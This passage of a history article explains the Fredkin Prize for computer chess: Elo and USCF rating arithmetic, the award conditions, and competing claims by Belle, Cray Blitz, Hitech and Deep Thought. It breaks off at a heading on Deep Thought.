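# The Fredkin Prize for Computer Chess: Master, Grandmaster Level and World Champion, 1980–1997

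## What was the Fredkin Prize, and how is chess strength measured?

The Fredkin Prize was a set of three awards for progress in computer chess. Edward Fredkin, a professor of computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded it in 1980 at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The main award was $100,000 for the makers of the first program to defeat the world chess champion. The conditions for two smaller intermediate prizes used the ratings of the United States Chess Federation (USCF), which tracks the strength of American tournament players. The makers of Belle, a machine from Bell Laboratories, won the first intermediate prize, and five graduate students at Carnegie Mellon won the second with Deep Thought. Three members of the IBM team behind Deep Blue shared the main award after their machine beat Garry Kasparov.

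| Stage | Condition | Winner | Date of the achievement | Date of the award | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master rank | A USCF rating of 2200 or more | Belle (Ken Thompson, Joe Condon) | 1982 or early 1983 | October 1983 | $5,000 |
| Grandmaster-level performance | A USCF performance rating of at least 2500 over 25 consecutive games | Deep Thought (Thomas Anantharaman, Mike Browne, Murray Campbell, Feng-hsiung Hsu, Andreas Nowatzyk) | November 1988 | 1988 or 1989 | $10,000 |
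| World champion | Victory over the world champion in a regulation match (several games at normal tournament time limits) | Deep Blue (Murray Campbell, A. Joseph Hoane Jr., Feng-hsiung Hsu) | May 1997 | 29 July 1997 | $100,000 |

Sources disagree on some of these dates. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) presented the last award at its annual conference, and AAAI's *Program & Exhibit Guide* (1997) dates Belle's achievement to 1981, which is probably too early. The Computer History Museum's *Valvo, Mittman, Newborn and Thompson at the 13th North American Computer Chess* (1982), a captioned photograph, dates Belle's master's rating to 1982. Dana Mackenzie, who played Belle on 21 February 1983, wrote that the machine had only recently reached that rank. For the second award, AAAI gives 1988 and the Chessprogramming wiki gives 1989. The paperwork for that award ran into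 the new year. On 17 December 1988, Hsu announced in AIList Digest (1988), an electronic newsletter for AI researchers, that Deep Thought had met the conditions but that the USCF had yet to certify the games.

The first condition depended on a rating, the second on a performance rating and the third on the result of one match. None required a chess title. Much of the confusion in later accounts comes from treating these as the same thing.

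### Ratings

Arpad Elo, a physics professor in Wisconsin and chairman of the USCF's rating committee, designed the system that the federation has used since 1960. The international chess federation, FIDE, adopted it in 1970. As Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, explained it, the aim was to make differences in rating convertible into expected scores, and scores into differences in rating. A win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as nothing. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, then A's expected score per game is

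E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

Suppose A is rated 2400 and B is rated 2200. The exponent is −200/400, or −0.5, and 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316. E is therefore 1/1.316, or about 0.76, so A should score about 76 points over 100 games. The formula does not predict how many of those points come from wins and how many from draws. Equal ratings give an E of 0.5, and a 400-point rating lead gives 0.91.

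Elo used a slightly different curve. He assumed that each player's performances vary around an average in a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 200 points. The difference between two players' performances then has a standard deviation of 200 × √2, or about 283 points. A lead of 200 points is 0.71 of that, which also gives an expectation of 76 per cent. The USCF later switched to the logistic curve in the formula above, according to *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan. The two curves differ noticeably only at the extremes. For a lead of 600 points, Elo's table gives 0.98 and the logistic formula gives 0.97.

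After a game or a tournament, the federation compares the points a player scored with the points the ratings led it to expect:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

K sets how far one result can move a rating. Elo gave it as 10 at FIDE and 32 at the USCF, where most events were short weekend tournaments and players' strength varied widely. With K at 32, a 2400 player who beats a 2200 player gains 32 × (1 − 0.76), or about 8 points. The same player loses about 24 points after a loss and about 8 after a draw. A player whose rating is too low will keep scoring above expectation and climb until the rating matches their strength. This correction takes a number of games, and until it is complete the published rating lags behind the player's strength.

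Elo judged his system by whether it predicted results. Before the 1972 world championship match, Bobby Fischer was rated 125 points above Boris Spassky, which implied that he would score 13.4 points in the 20 games they actually played. He scored 12.5, and the difference of 0.9 was well within the standard deviation of about 2.2 points that Elo calculated for a match of that length.

Because newcomers have no old rating to update, the USCF gave players with fewer than 25 games against rated opponents a provisional rating computed from their results alone. Once they had played enough games for an established rating, it switched them to the updating formula. Elo would have preferred a minimum of 30 games. One of the makers of the chess program Cray Blitz, a rival of Belle, recalled in the forum thread *Question about Program called Belle* that in 1983 their program had a rating of 2250, above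 the master line, but needed about five more rated games for it to count.

### Performance ratings

A performance rating measures one set of games and ignores whatever the player did before. In Regan's definition it is the rating at which the player's expected score against those particular opponents would equal the score the player actually made. Elo's working version takes the average rating of the opponents and adds the difference that corresponds to the percentage score. A still rougher version needs no table:

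performance rating = average rating of opponents + 400 × (wins − losses) / games

A hypothetical program with an established rating of 2300 plays eight tournament games against opponents all rated 2350. It wins five, draws two and loses one, scoring 6 points out of 8, or 75 per cent. On the logistic curve, that score corresponds to a lead of 191 points over the opponents, so the program performed at 2541. The rough formula gives 2350 + 400 × 4/8, or 2550, which is close enough for most purposes.

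The program's rating before the tournament was 2300, which gave it an expected score of 0.43 per game, or 3.43 in all. It scored 2.57 points more than expected, so with K at 32 its rating rises by 82 points to 2382, compared with a performance rating of 2541. Both figures are correct, and which is the better measure of the program's strength depends on its history. If its makers have rebuilt it since the earlier games, those results describe a program that no longer exists, and the performance rating is the fairer guide. If nothing has changed, the older games are still good evidence, so the rating that includes them is the better guide.

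The price of a performance rating is noise. Elo tabulated the standard deviation of a rating that rests on a given number of games:

| Games | Standard deviation, in rating points | Chance of lying within 100 points of the true strength |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 126.5 | 57% |
| 10 | 89.4 | 74% |
| 25 | 56.6 | 92% |
| 50 | 40.0 | 98.8% |
| 100 | 28.3 | 99.8% |

The error in the middle column is 283 divided by the square root of the number of games, so halving it takes four times as many games. For the invented program's eight games, the error is 100 points, so true strengths of 2450 and 2630 would both fit the result well. The method can fail for very short runs. A player who wins every game has no finite performance rating, because no finite rating gives an expected score of 100 per cent.

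By the same figures, a player with a true strength of 2450 would reach a performance rating of 2500 over the 25 games of the second Fredkin condition about one time in five, by luck alone. For a player at 2400, the chance is about one in 25. These odds apply to a set of games chosen in advance, and they improve if the player may count the best run of 25 from a longer record. Elo's figures also treat the opponents' ratings as exact, which they never are. He compared the exercise to measuring the position of a bobbing cork with a metre stick that is waving in the wind.

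Three measures of Deep Thought's strength differed by as much as 194 points. In AIList Digest, Hsu put its performance at about 2660 over the 25 games that counted for the prize and at 2745 in an eight-game tournament in November 1988. Its USCF rating after that tournament was 2551, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

### Titles

Ratings change with every event, but players keep the titles that a federation awards them. The two relevant titles here are FIDE's international master and the higher title of grandmaster. Regan gives the required FIDE ratings as 2400 and 2500. FIDE also required qualifying results in sufficiently strong tournaments, so a high rating alone did not make anyone a grandmaster. In the United States, a master needed a rating of 2200 and a senior master needed 2400. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Hitech, another Carnegie Mellon machine, was the first machine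 to play at senior master level, in 1988, but the Fredkin Prize had no stage for that level.

A player's title is only a rough guide to strength. David Levy, an international master who bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him within ten years, had a FIDE rating of 2380 in 1971, slightly below the level for his own title. By contrast, Hans Berliner (1989) wrote in *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize* that players generally thought Igor Ivanov, an international master who lost to Deep Thought in August 1988, was as strong as the average grandmaster.

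Short accounts of the prize misstate its conditions. AAAI, which presented the final award, described the second stage as one for reaching "international master status", and Time magazine described it as an award for the first computer with a "grand-master rating". The condition was a performance over 25 games, which is neither a title nor a rating. Mental Floss' *A Brief History of Deep Blue, IBM's Chess Computer* gives different conditions, describing Belle as a machine that beat a chess master and Deep Thought as one that beat an international master. Beating a master once is much easier than becoming one. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1800, 400 points below the master line, is expected to score about one point in eleven against a 2200 player. Hsu's announcement credited Deep Thought with five wins and two draws in seven games against international masters, so a single win against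 one could not have been the condition for the prize.

### The American and the international scale

USCF and FIDE ratings are on different scales. The Elo formula uses only the differences between ratings, so if a federation added 100 points to every member's rating, no expected score between its members would change. Elo acknowledged that the number assigned to any level of play is arbitrary. Each federation rates its own pool of players, and the two sets of ratings can drift apart without anyone in either pool noticing. They can be compared only through people who play in both.

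In his December 1988 announcement, Hsu wrote that USCF ratings usually ran about 70 to 100 points above FIDE ratings. For example, he put Kasparov, then world champion with a FIDE rating of about 2760, at 2830 to 2860 on the USCF scale. Hsu did not say how he had arrived at the gap. He was a party to the prize claim, but the remark hardly served his interest, since it made his machine's ratings look less impressive.

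If he was right, the 2500 USCF rating required by the second Fredkin condition corresponded to a FIDE rating of only 2400 to 2430, near the bottom of what FIDE required of an international master. FIDE's grandmaster threshold of 2500 would have been 2570 to 2600 in USCF terms. The lower FIDE equivalent may be why the conference programme used the phrase "international master status", though the programme doesn't explain it. Despite the name "grandmaster-level", a program could meet the condition while playing below FIDE's grandmaster standard, so judging Deep Thought's strength requires knowing how far above the threshold it played.

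People at the time were not careful to distinguish FIDE ratings from USCF ratings. In the same issue of AIList Digest, another contributor, John Nagle, put the best commercial chess machine "just above FIDE 2200" and, in the next sentence, put Deep Thought above 2500 without naming a federation. A reader would conclude that the machines were about 300 points apart. If the second figure was a USCF rating, as it probably was, some 70 to 100 of those points came from the change of scale.

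The gap between FIDE and USCF ratings also changes over time. Regan describes proven drift between FIDE ratings and those of national federations, and a new conversion from FIDE to USCF ratings was on the agenda when Glickman (2024) reported on the state of the American system in *US Chess Ratings Workshop*. Hsu's estimate of 70 to 100 points is for the end of 1988, so subtracting it from Belle's rating of five years earlier would be a guess.

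## What did the prize require at each stage, and who judged it?

Edward Fredkin (1934–2023) was an entrepreneur and computer scientist. Alex Williams wrote in a New York Times obituary, excerpted in *Edward Fredkin, RIP* (2023), that Fredkin left college after a year and in 1962 founded a company that built programmable film readers, which let computers analyse camera recordings such as Air Force radar data. According to MIT News, he became a full professor at MIT at 34 and worked there on Project MAC, an early computing programme. Williams also credits him with developing an early processing system for chess, so he had some knowledge of computer chess when he funded the prize.

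The offer was, as Mental Floss describes it, a challenge to other computer scientists. Fredkin promised to pay for a result rather than fund research, and his foundation owed nothing until somebody produced that result. When the foundation later added a prize for mathematics by computer, Amarel (1984), in *Fredkin Prize for Computer Math Discovery*, quoted the head of its rules committee as hoping the money would stimulate research. The chess prize presumably had the same purpose.

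The Fredkin Foundation provided the money and Carnegie Mellon held it, so newspapers tended to treat the prize as the university's own. Kristof (1982), in *Computers near supremacy across the chessboard*, wrote that Carnegie Mellon had offered the $100,000, and the Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize* called it "Carnegie Mellon University's Fredkin Prize". AAAI's magazine published the terms and progress reports. The first match under Fredkin's name took place at Stanford during AAAI's first national conference, and the last award was presented at its 1997 conference. AAAI's first president, Allen Newell, was a Carnegie Mellon professor.

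Thompson and Condon collected the first intermediate prize at the world computer chess championship in New York, so AAAI did not host every ceremony. The Computer History Museum's photograph *Thompson and Condon receiving Fredkin prize* (1983) shows Thompson holding the plaque. At the same event, the USCF gave Belle a certificate as the first program to reach a master rating. The prize came from a separate body but depended on the USCF's rating calculations.

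Kristof explained that the university kept the $100,000 for the main award and used the interest on it for other prizes and competitions in computer chess. At 8 per cent a year, for instance, that sum earns $8,000, so less than two years' interest would cover both intermediate prizes. Because the interest was spent, the main award stayed at $100,000 while American consumer prices nearly doubled between 1980 and 1997, and Deep Blue's makers received roughly half of what Fredkin had offered in real terms.

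### The main condition

AI Magazine, AAAI's journal, reported in 1981 that the $100,000 was for defeating the world champion in "official competition". The phrase rules out a casual game but does not specify the number of games, the time limit, or the body whose approval makes a competition official.

Kristof described a different feat, writing that the money would go to the programmer of the first computer "that wins the world championship", and Williams used almost the same words four decades later. Taken literally, this condition is much harder to meet than the one in AI Magazine. A program could beat the champion in a specially arranged match, but to win the title it would have to be admitted to the championship, and the organisers would have to agree that a machine could be champion.

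That second difficulty had already come up in state championships. Hitech, Carnegie Mellon's other leading chess machine, finished first in the Pennsylvania championship in 1987, and people asked only afterwards whether a computer could be state champion. *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master* (Berliner, 1988) reports that the organisers settled the question in the next year's rules. Hitech won again and received the title, but it was not eligible for the $400 first prize. According to Kristof, Mississippi already had a computer as state champion in 1982. No such permission existed for the world title, so under a literal reading of "wins the world championship", the award would have depended partly on chess officials.

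Amarel described the chess award more loosely, as one for "a world champion computer chess system". That could almost have described Belle, which Kristof had called the world champion in computer chess two years earlier. The Los Angeles Times wrote in 1997 that the prize was for the first computer to beat a world champion. By that wording, a single game might have been enough. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in one game in February 1996 but lost the match, and its makers did not collect the prize until it won a match the following year.

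Chance plays a larger part in a short match than in a long one. By the Elo formula, a program rated 100 points below the champion should score 0.36 points per game. If no games are drawn, its chance of winning more games than the champion is 36 per cent in one game, about 13 per cent over six games and about 5 per cent over 24, the traditional length of a title match. Draws would change these figures, but the program's chance would still fall as the match got longer. The strength a program needed to win was therefore unclear in any offer that did not fix the number of games.

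Berliner (1991) published the three-page *Rules for Awarding the Fredkin Prize for Chess* in the ICCA Journal, the periodical of the International Computer Chess Association, 11 years after the original offer. By then both intermediate prizes had been won and only the $100,000 prize remained. Press accounts of the final award do not repeat his terms on match length, time limits, the choice of opponent or human help, so it remains unclear what the 1991 rules required on those points and how they differed from the 1980 terms.

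### The two intermediate prizes

The dates when the foundation added the smaller awards are less certain than the dates when people won them. Kristof mentioned "other prizes" in August 1982 without giving a sum or a condition. In January 1984, Amarel announced that the foundation had recently paid the first-stage prize of $5,000 to the developers of "the first computer system to achieve a Master rating in tournament chess". In AIList Digest of December 1988, Hsu described the second-stage prize as $10,000 for the first chess computer "to perform at over 2500" for 25 consecutive games. So the $5,000 stage existed by October 1983, when Thompson and Condon received the award, and the $10,000 stage by the end of 1988. Both descriptions date from after a machine had qualified, so they are weaker evidence of the original terms than an advance announcement would be.

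The first condition was a rating and the second was a performance rating over 25 games, which was also the number of games a newcomer needed for an established USCF rating. The second condition was therefore roughly what a new player would have had to do to establish a rating of 2500. The foundation may have taken the figure of 25 from the federation's rule, but this is a guess.

The 25-game requirement also prevented one good tournament from deciding the prize. At the Pennsylvania championship in July 1988, Hitech scored 4.5 out of 5, and Berliner gave its performance rating as 2507. That was above the rating required for the $10,000 prize, but a performance rating based on five games has an error of about 126 points. Over the 48 American rated games Hitech had played since August 1987, its performance rating was 2440. Berliner claimed the rank of senior master for Hitech based on an estimated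 rating of 2405, but did not claim the prize.

The word "consecutive" stopped a team from leaving out a bad tournament in the middle of a run, but Hsu's wording did not specify where the run had to begin or set a minimum strength for the opponents. By the rough formula for performance ratings, a program could reach exactly 2500 without meeting a single master if it won all 25 games against players averaging 2100. Hitech's record shows why the quality of opposition matters. It had won all 15 of its games against players below 2200 but scored 1 point out of 8 against members of the American top 50. Requiring, say, ten games against grandmasters would have tested grandmaster-level play more directly, but it would have been much harder to arrange. Deep Thought had played only three grandmasters in its first 42 rated games.

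Judging these two stages took little discretion. A program's makers could calculate its rating themselves, and Berliner wrote that his team's figures had never differed from the USCF's by more than 2 points. The USCF then had to verify the results. Once the games were certified, anyone with the opponents' ratings could check whether the program had passed. This protected the award from the preferences of whoever administered it, at least after the foundation had settled the condition.

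The federation could certify only games that people had agreed to play, so the field in Hitech's 25 games was partly self-selected. According to Berliner, about a third of all players used their right to refuse a computer as an opponent. Of those who did play, about 80 per cent seemed well prepared for Hitech, and some told his team that they had collected and studied every game of the machine they could find. The refusals could have lowered Hitech's performance rating by removing some easy points, if the players who refused were the ones most likely to lose, or raised it by removing some hard games, if they were strong players who didn't want to risk their own ratings.

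### The matches and the Masters Open

Carnegie Mellon had staged games between people and programs before Fredkin made his offer. In April 1977 David Levy, the international master who had bet against the computers, came to Pittsburgh to play what Carnegie Mellon University (1977) billed as the most successful chess program running on the fastest computer. Levy was to sit alone in a quiet room with a computer terminal while spectators elsewhere in the building watched on closed-circuit television. This setup kept the audience's reactions away from him and allowed Berliner, who was to provide the commentary, to explain the game aloud during play.

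The first match under Fredkin's name followed at Stanford on 18 and 19 August 1980. CHESS 4.9 played a human opponent with a similar rating. The program belonged to the Northwestern University series by David Slate and Larry Atkin, which had dominated computer chess in the 1970s. No stage of the prize was at stake, since the opponent was not the world champion and the program was well short of the later milestones. Berliner's account, "First Fredkin challenge match", appeared in the October 1980 SIGART Newsletter, a bulletin for AI researchers.

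An opponent of equal rating is a sensible choice for such a match because either side could win, and a program that its makers' latest changes haven't improved should still score about half. But two days of chess are too few to measure improvement well. By Elo's figures, even four games leave an error of about 141 points in a performance rating, so a program could improve by a whole rating class without its results showing it. The match was more useful in other ways, such as giving the programmers a serious game to study and letting an audience of AI researchers see how the machine played.

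A larger event, the Fredkin Masters Open, took place in Pittsburgh from 28 to 30 May 1988. More than 20 masters and four computers played. Berliner recorded in his report on the second intermediate prize that Deep Thought, then in its first month, tied for second place, ahead of Hitech, ChipTest and a fourth computer. ChipTest, Deep Thought's predecessor, had won the North American computer championship the year before. Hitech scored 3.5 out of 6, which Berliner called mediocre.

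A tournament of this kind gave a program several games against strong opponents in one weekend, which was valuable because so many players elsewhere declined to play a machine. A program would need only a little more than four such weekends to complete 25 games. Rival machines also faced a similar field at the same event, so the final standings in Pittsburgh were enough to compare Hitech and Deep Thought. A comparison from separate tournaments would have depended on the ratings of two sets of opponents. Six games each were still too few to separate two machines of nearly equal strength.

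Ordinary tournaments paid the makers little, even when their machines won. In November 1988, Deep Thought tied for first with the grandmaster Tony Miles in a California tournament with a $130,000 prize fund, but as a computer it could not receive any of the money. This exclusion did not apply to the $10,000 intermediate prize, because the foundation was paying the people who had built the machine.

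### Hans Berliner's double position

Hans Berliner wrote much of what the AI community read about the prize, including the account of the first Fredkin match, the report of the award to Deep Thought and the 1991 rules. Born in Berlin in 1929, he won the fifth world championship in correspondence chess, in which players send their moves by post. He took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 1975 and stayed as a senior research scientist until 1998, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Hans Berliner Was a Pioneer in Computer Chess* (2017). When Kristof sought comment on the prize in 1982, Berliner assured him that somebody would win it.

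Berliner was also a competitor, as leader of the Hitech project. He had high hopes for the machine, and wrote its chess knowledge and most of its opening book. In November 1985, with the $10,000 still unclaimed, the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Knows the Right Moves, Is Master at Game of Chess* reported an ambition to have Hitech among the country's top 50 players by the end of 1986. It was ranked 190th in 1987. By then the students who would build Deep Thought were working on a faster machine at the same university.

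The Hitech and Deep Thought teams overlapped. Murray Campbell, a member of the Deep Thought team, had also helped with Hitech's opening book, and Berliner called him "my alter-ego" in discussions of chess ideas. Campbell had given Hitech a search method that he developed with Anantharaman and Hsu, two of his Deep Thought colleagues. The method looks further ahead where one move seems much better than the alternatives. There was also friction between the teams. Hitech, which shared some code with ChipTest, was already entered in the 1987 American Open, and ChipTest stayed out after the Hitech team objected. Hsu ended his December 1988 announcement by thanking twelve people and four academic advisors, including Ken Thompson, who had won the first intermediate prize, and Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon, but not Berliner.

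This arrangement is awkward for any prize, because a person who writes the rules can favour the kind of machine he is building, and one who reports the results can make his own machine look better. There is slight evidence of the second problem. Berliner's 1988 article gave Hitech's score at the Fredkin Masters Open without mentioning that Deep Thought had finished ahead of it. He did say so the following year in his report on the award, where he also wrote that Deep Thought had "astounded everyone" by beating Igor Ivanov. Between the two, he published *Hitech Defeats Denker in AGS Challenge Match*, an enthusiastic account of his machine's victory over the veteran grandmaster Arnold Denker. Carnegie Mellon's obituary counts Hitech as the first computer to beat a grandmaster, while Hsu claimed a first for Deep Thought's win over Bent Larsen. The claims are compatible, because Hsu limited his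 to regular tournaments and Hitech had beaten Denker in a match, but each team chose the description that put its own machine first.

There is no sign that Berliner's interest affected who received the money. Hitech was a serious contender for only one award, which went to its rival, Deep Thought. Adding a stage for senior master would have been the obvious way to favour Hitech, but nobody did so. The USCF certified the games on which Deep Thought's claim depended. Others also settled the best-documented dispute over Hitech's results, which was with Cray Blitz at the 1986 world computer championship in Cologne and had no connection with the prize. Papers at the University of Alberta record that the board of the International Computer Chess Association resolved it.

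The 1991 rules are harder to assess, because a chess federation's rating calculations could not decide the last stage, which left more to the judgement of whoever drafted its terms. Hsu and Campbell had by then taken their work to IBM, so Berliner was writing rules for two former rivals. In 1997, while he was still on Carnegie Mellon's staff, they and Hoane received the full $100,000, so the outcome does not support the suspicion that he wrote the rules to deny them the prize.

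## Was Belle the first program to reach master rank?

Belle was the first program with an established USCF rating of 2200 or more. The federation and the Fredkin Foundation both honoured it for this in October 1983. Another program, Cray Blitz, had a provisional rating above 2200 two years earlier, so some histories list it as the first master.

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, wrote Belle's software, and Joe Condon, a physicist, designed its hardware. Marsh's *In 1983, This Bell Labs Computer Was the First Machine* explains that Belle relied on brute force, examining every possible move, then every reply, and so on to a set depth. Special circuits generated the moves and evaluated the positions. Robert Hyatt, a co-author of Cray Blitz, wrote in the forum thread *Question about Program called Belle* that the 1980 version examined 160,000 positions a second and searched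 eight plies deep, or four turns for each player.

Belle missed anything that took more moves to develop than its search covered. When Mackenzie beat Belle in February 1983, the machine moved a bishop to protect a pawn, and its evaluation of its position improved from 2.53 pawns behind to 0.75 behind. Mackenzie could see that the bishop would never stop his pawn on the other side of the board from becoming a queen, but the promotion was too many moves away for Belle's search to find. Even with this weakness, Belle had reached a rank that few people attain. In November 1985 the Los Angeles Times counted 766 masters among the USCF's 30,902 rated players, or about 2.5 per cent.

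### The certificate and the rating

The earliest account of the USCF's certificate is Marsland's (1983) *Albertan Ties for Second in World Championship!?*, published in a Canadian chess magazine the month after the New York championship. It reports that the federation recognised Belle during the event as the first program with a US master rating. Marsland had entered his own program, Awit, and had no obvious reason to flatter Belle. Amarel's notice of January 1984 fits this date, since it describes the $5,000 award as recent. Neither writer gives Belle's rating or says when it passed 2200.

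Belle finished in a four-way tie for sixth in New York, and Cray Blitz won the championship undefeated, according to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where one of Cray Blitz's programmers worked. Hyatt recalled that David Welch presented Thompson with the certificate after Belle had lost to Cray Blitz in the last round. Cray Blitz examined only about 20,000 positions a second, but Hyatt said it searched one ply deeper than Belle, and Marsland also reported that it searched more deeply. A program that tries the best move first can reject most of the alternatives without searching them fully, and Belle's circuits could sort moves only crudely. The defeat did not affect Belle's master rating, which depended on its results in USCF tournaments.

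Sources differ on Belle's rating. In *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master*, Berliner gave its highest rating as 2203, and a second programmer in the forum thread gave the same number for its first established master rating. Hyatt remembered 2208 but accepted that 2203 was possible. The Livermore history gives 2250, and *Computer Chess History, did you know* (Wentworth, 2001), a chronology posted to a computer chess forum, gives 2263.

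The lowest figure, 2203, has the best support. Berliner wrote that Hitech broke the computer record in October 1985 with a rating of 2233, which could not have been a record if Belle had already reached 2250. Berliner led the Hitech project and so had an interest in a low figure for Belle, but David Gertler of the USCF supported him. Gertler told the Los Angeles Times in November 1985, when Hitech was rated about 2250, that it was the highest-rated computer the federation had ever had. The newspaper added that Belle had since slipped to expert, the class below master. A single loss to an equally rated player would have been enough to drop Belle to expert from 2203, but from 2250 it would have taken about four in a row, and Mackenzie recalled that Thompson last entered Belle in competitions in 1983.

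The two higher figures appear only in much later accounts, and both could be mistakes. Hyatt gave 2250 as Cray Blitz's rating in 1983, so the Livermore history, which is mainly about Cray Blitz, may have attached the number to the wrong program. Wentworth's 2263 may be a typo for 2203, since they differ by only one digit.

Belle's rating of 2203 was three points above the minimum for a master. Given the error that Elo calculated for 25 games, the odds that Belle's true strength was at least 2200 were barely better than even. This uncertainty didn't affect the award, which depended only on the rating.

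### The 1983 U.S. Open

Some accounts attribute Belle's master rank to its result at the U.S. Open in August 1983, where they say it scored 8.5 points from 12 games, with a performance rating of 2363. But if Mackenzie is right that Belle already had a master rating in February, it had passed 2200 before the tournament. Marsland, Amarel and Berliner describe the rank without mentioning the U.S. Open result.

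The two numbers are consistent with each other. A score of 8.5 out of 12 is 71 per cent, which corresponds to a rating advantage of about 154 points on the logistic curve, so Belle's opponents would have averaged about 2209. The performance is harder to reconcile with Belle's rating. A program rated 2203 at the start would have been expected to score 5.9 points in those 12 games. With K at 32, the extra 2.6 points would have raised its rating to about 2286, higher than any rating the sources give for Belle.

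If the federation was by then using a smaller K for strong players, such as 24, Belle would have left the tournament at about 2265, very close to Wentworth's 2263. His figure may have arisen this way, which would make 2203 the rating before the Open and 2263 the rating after it. But that would mean Gertler, who worked for the organisation that calculated the ratings, was wrong about the record in 1985. More likely, the reported performance is too high, or Belle entered the Open rated well below 2200.

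### 1981, 1982 or 1983?

The 1981 date in AAAI's conference programme does not match when Belle was built. Berliner and Hyatt both dated the fast version to 1980, and according to Marsh, an earlier version won its first computer championship in 1978.

Belle's win in the 1981 North American computer championship does not explain it either. Belle beat Cray Blitz on the way, but its opponents were other programs, and wins against them could not have given it a rating among human players. The Association for Computing Machinery organised the championship, and the proceedings of its conference that year included an item that the Chessprogramming wiki's *ACM 1981* lists as "Computer chess: Master level play in 1981?" The question mark would be odd if Belle had already earned the rank.

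The date of the payment is further evidence against 1981. The USCF could confirm a rating from its own records, so the foundation would have had little reason to wait two years to pay. It paid Deep Thought's makers within about a year of the qualifying games, and possibly within weeks.

The most likely explanation is a mistake, possibly from confusing Belle with Cray Blitz. Mental Floss describes a 1981 Bell Laboratories computer that beat a chess master. Cray Blitz did beat a master in 1981, in Mississippi, so somebody may have given its date to Belle. Mental Floss may equally have garbled AAAI's version, which would leave the origin of AAAI's date unexplained.

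The 1982 and 1983 dates are easier to reconcile. If Belle passed 2200 through games played late in 1982, the Computer History Museum's date is right, and so is Mackenzie's recollection that the achievement was still recent in February 1983. He was writing decades later, but he had good reason to remember the tournament because he also earned his first expert rating from it.

A chronology that one contributor pasted into the forum thread gives the date as October 1983, which would then be the date of the certificate. It also gives Belle's rating that month as 2203, but Belle may not have stayed above 2200 since the winter. Mackenzie was rated 1989 before their game. If Belle was rated 2203, losing to him lowered its rating by about 25 points, enough to put it below the master threshold. Belle could therefore have reached master rank in 1982, lost it in February 1983 and regained it by October.

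### Cray Blitz in Mississippi

Hyatt and Albert Gower wrote Cray Blitz at the University of Southern Mississippi, and Harry Nelson of Livermore later joined them to make it run faster on Cray supercomputers. In 1981 the program entered the Mississippi State Championship and won all five of its games. In the fourth round it beat Joe Sentef, who had a master's rating of 2262. According to comments on the chessgames.com page *Cray Blitz (Computer)*, Sentef was the defending champion and the only master in the state. He lost a piece to a short combination on move 47, and the game ended eight moves later with the program announcing a forced mate. The commenter who remembered the event thought published versions of the game usually call Sentef only "Human" probably because he was unhappy with the publicity.

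The same commenter recalled that the state title went to an expert who had refused to play the computer, but Kristof wrote in 1982 that Mississippi's champion was a computer. Perhaps the program finished first but was ineligible for the title, as happened to Hitech in Pennsylvania six years later.

Cray Blitz's claim to be first rests on its performance rating of 2258 over five games. The chronology in the forum thread lists both Cray Blitz, in 1981, and Belle, in 1983, as the first computer to gain a master rating. Regan (2017), in *Chess and Informatics*, put Cray Blitz first and Belle soon after, though he placed the word "Master" in quotation marks. Wentworth listed the same score and performance rating for Cray Blitz but named Belle as the first program with a master rating.

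Hyatt rejected the claim. Replying to the chronology in *Question about Program called Belle*, he called it "not the whole truth", because the federation had listed the rating as 2258/5, a provisional rating of 2258 after five games. He wrote that Belle was the first program with an official rating above 2200. An official rating required 24 games. His rejection carries weight because he helped write the program that would have benefited from the claim.

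He also explained how five games could produce a rating. At the time, the USCF restarted a program's rating when it moved to a different computer, so the move to the Cray erased the program's earlier record. Its new rating was therefore based only on its performance in the Mississippi tournament. If the older results had still counted, the five wins would only have raised its previous rating.

The 2258 is also consistent with master strength but weak evidence for it. For a perfect score, the rough formula adds 400 points to the opponents' average rating. If the federation used this formula, the five opponents averaged 1858, and the four besides Sentef averaged about 1757, well below the expert class. By the Elo formula, ignoring draws, a program with a true strength of 2100 would win all five games against such opponents about one time in six.

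Accepting a performance over a few games would also mean giving the honour to an older program. According to Wentworth, CHESS 4.5 won the Minnesota Open in 1977 with five wins and one loss, for a performance rating of 2271. That was 13 points higher than Cray Blitz's rating, over one more game and four years earlier. Berliner put the rating of the next version, CHESS 4.6, at only about 1900. Of the two results, only Cray Blitz's counted as a master rating, largely because that program had just started a new rating record.

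The wording of the prize gives Cray Blitz a slightly stronger claim than Hyatt allowed. Amarel's description of the award does not exclude a provisional rating, so 2258 after five tournament games might have qualified, provided the foundation was already offering the $5,000 in 1981. The foundation paid Belle's makers, which suggests that it followed the federation's distinction between provisional and established ratings. For the second intermediate prize it specified a minimum number of games, which would have removed the ambiguity in the first.

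Cray Blitz never completed the required games. Hyatt gave its rating in October 1983 as 2250 but said elsewhere in the thread that it had risen from 2258, so his memory of the numbers is not exact. Berliner took the lack of games as a sign of weakness, writing that the program had never done much on the human rating scale because its chess knowledge was poor. Hyatt blamed the organisers, many of whom had begun advertising their tournaments as closed to computers.

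The results between Belle and Cray Blitz do little to support Berliner's explanation. Belle won their championship game in 1981, they drew in 1982, and Cray Blitz won in 1983. If Belle was a master, Cray Blitz was probably close to one. Cray Blitz lost a match to David Levy 4–0 in 1984, but Levy was an international master, and two of the losses were due to hardware failures.

Belle's main advantage was probably that it was easier to take to tournaments. It was a self-contained machine, and Marsh writes that it played every week at a chess club in Westfield, New Jersey, for almost ten years. Cray Blitz needed time on somebody else's supercomputer and a telephone line to reach it. At the New York championship, the organisers paid $45,000 in telephone bills for the competitors. Few weekend tournaments could have covered similar bills, and a rating based on 24 games favoured a machine that could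 play regularly.

Cray Blitz has a better claim to being the first program to beat a master in a tournament game. Wentworth also credited Belle with this, in 1983, but *How Computers Play Chess*, by Levy and Monty Newborn, gives the moves of Cray Blitz's game against Sentef and dates it to 1981. The claim depends on counting only tournament games, since Regan dates the first win by a computer over a master to 1978, when CHESS 4.7 beat Levy in one game of the match that decided his bet.

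## Was Deep Thought a grandmaster-level player in 1988?

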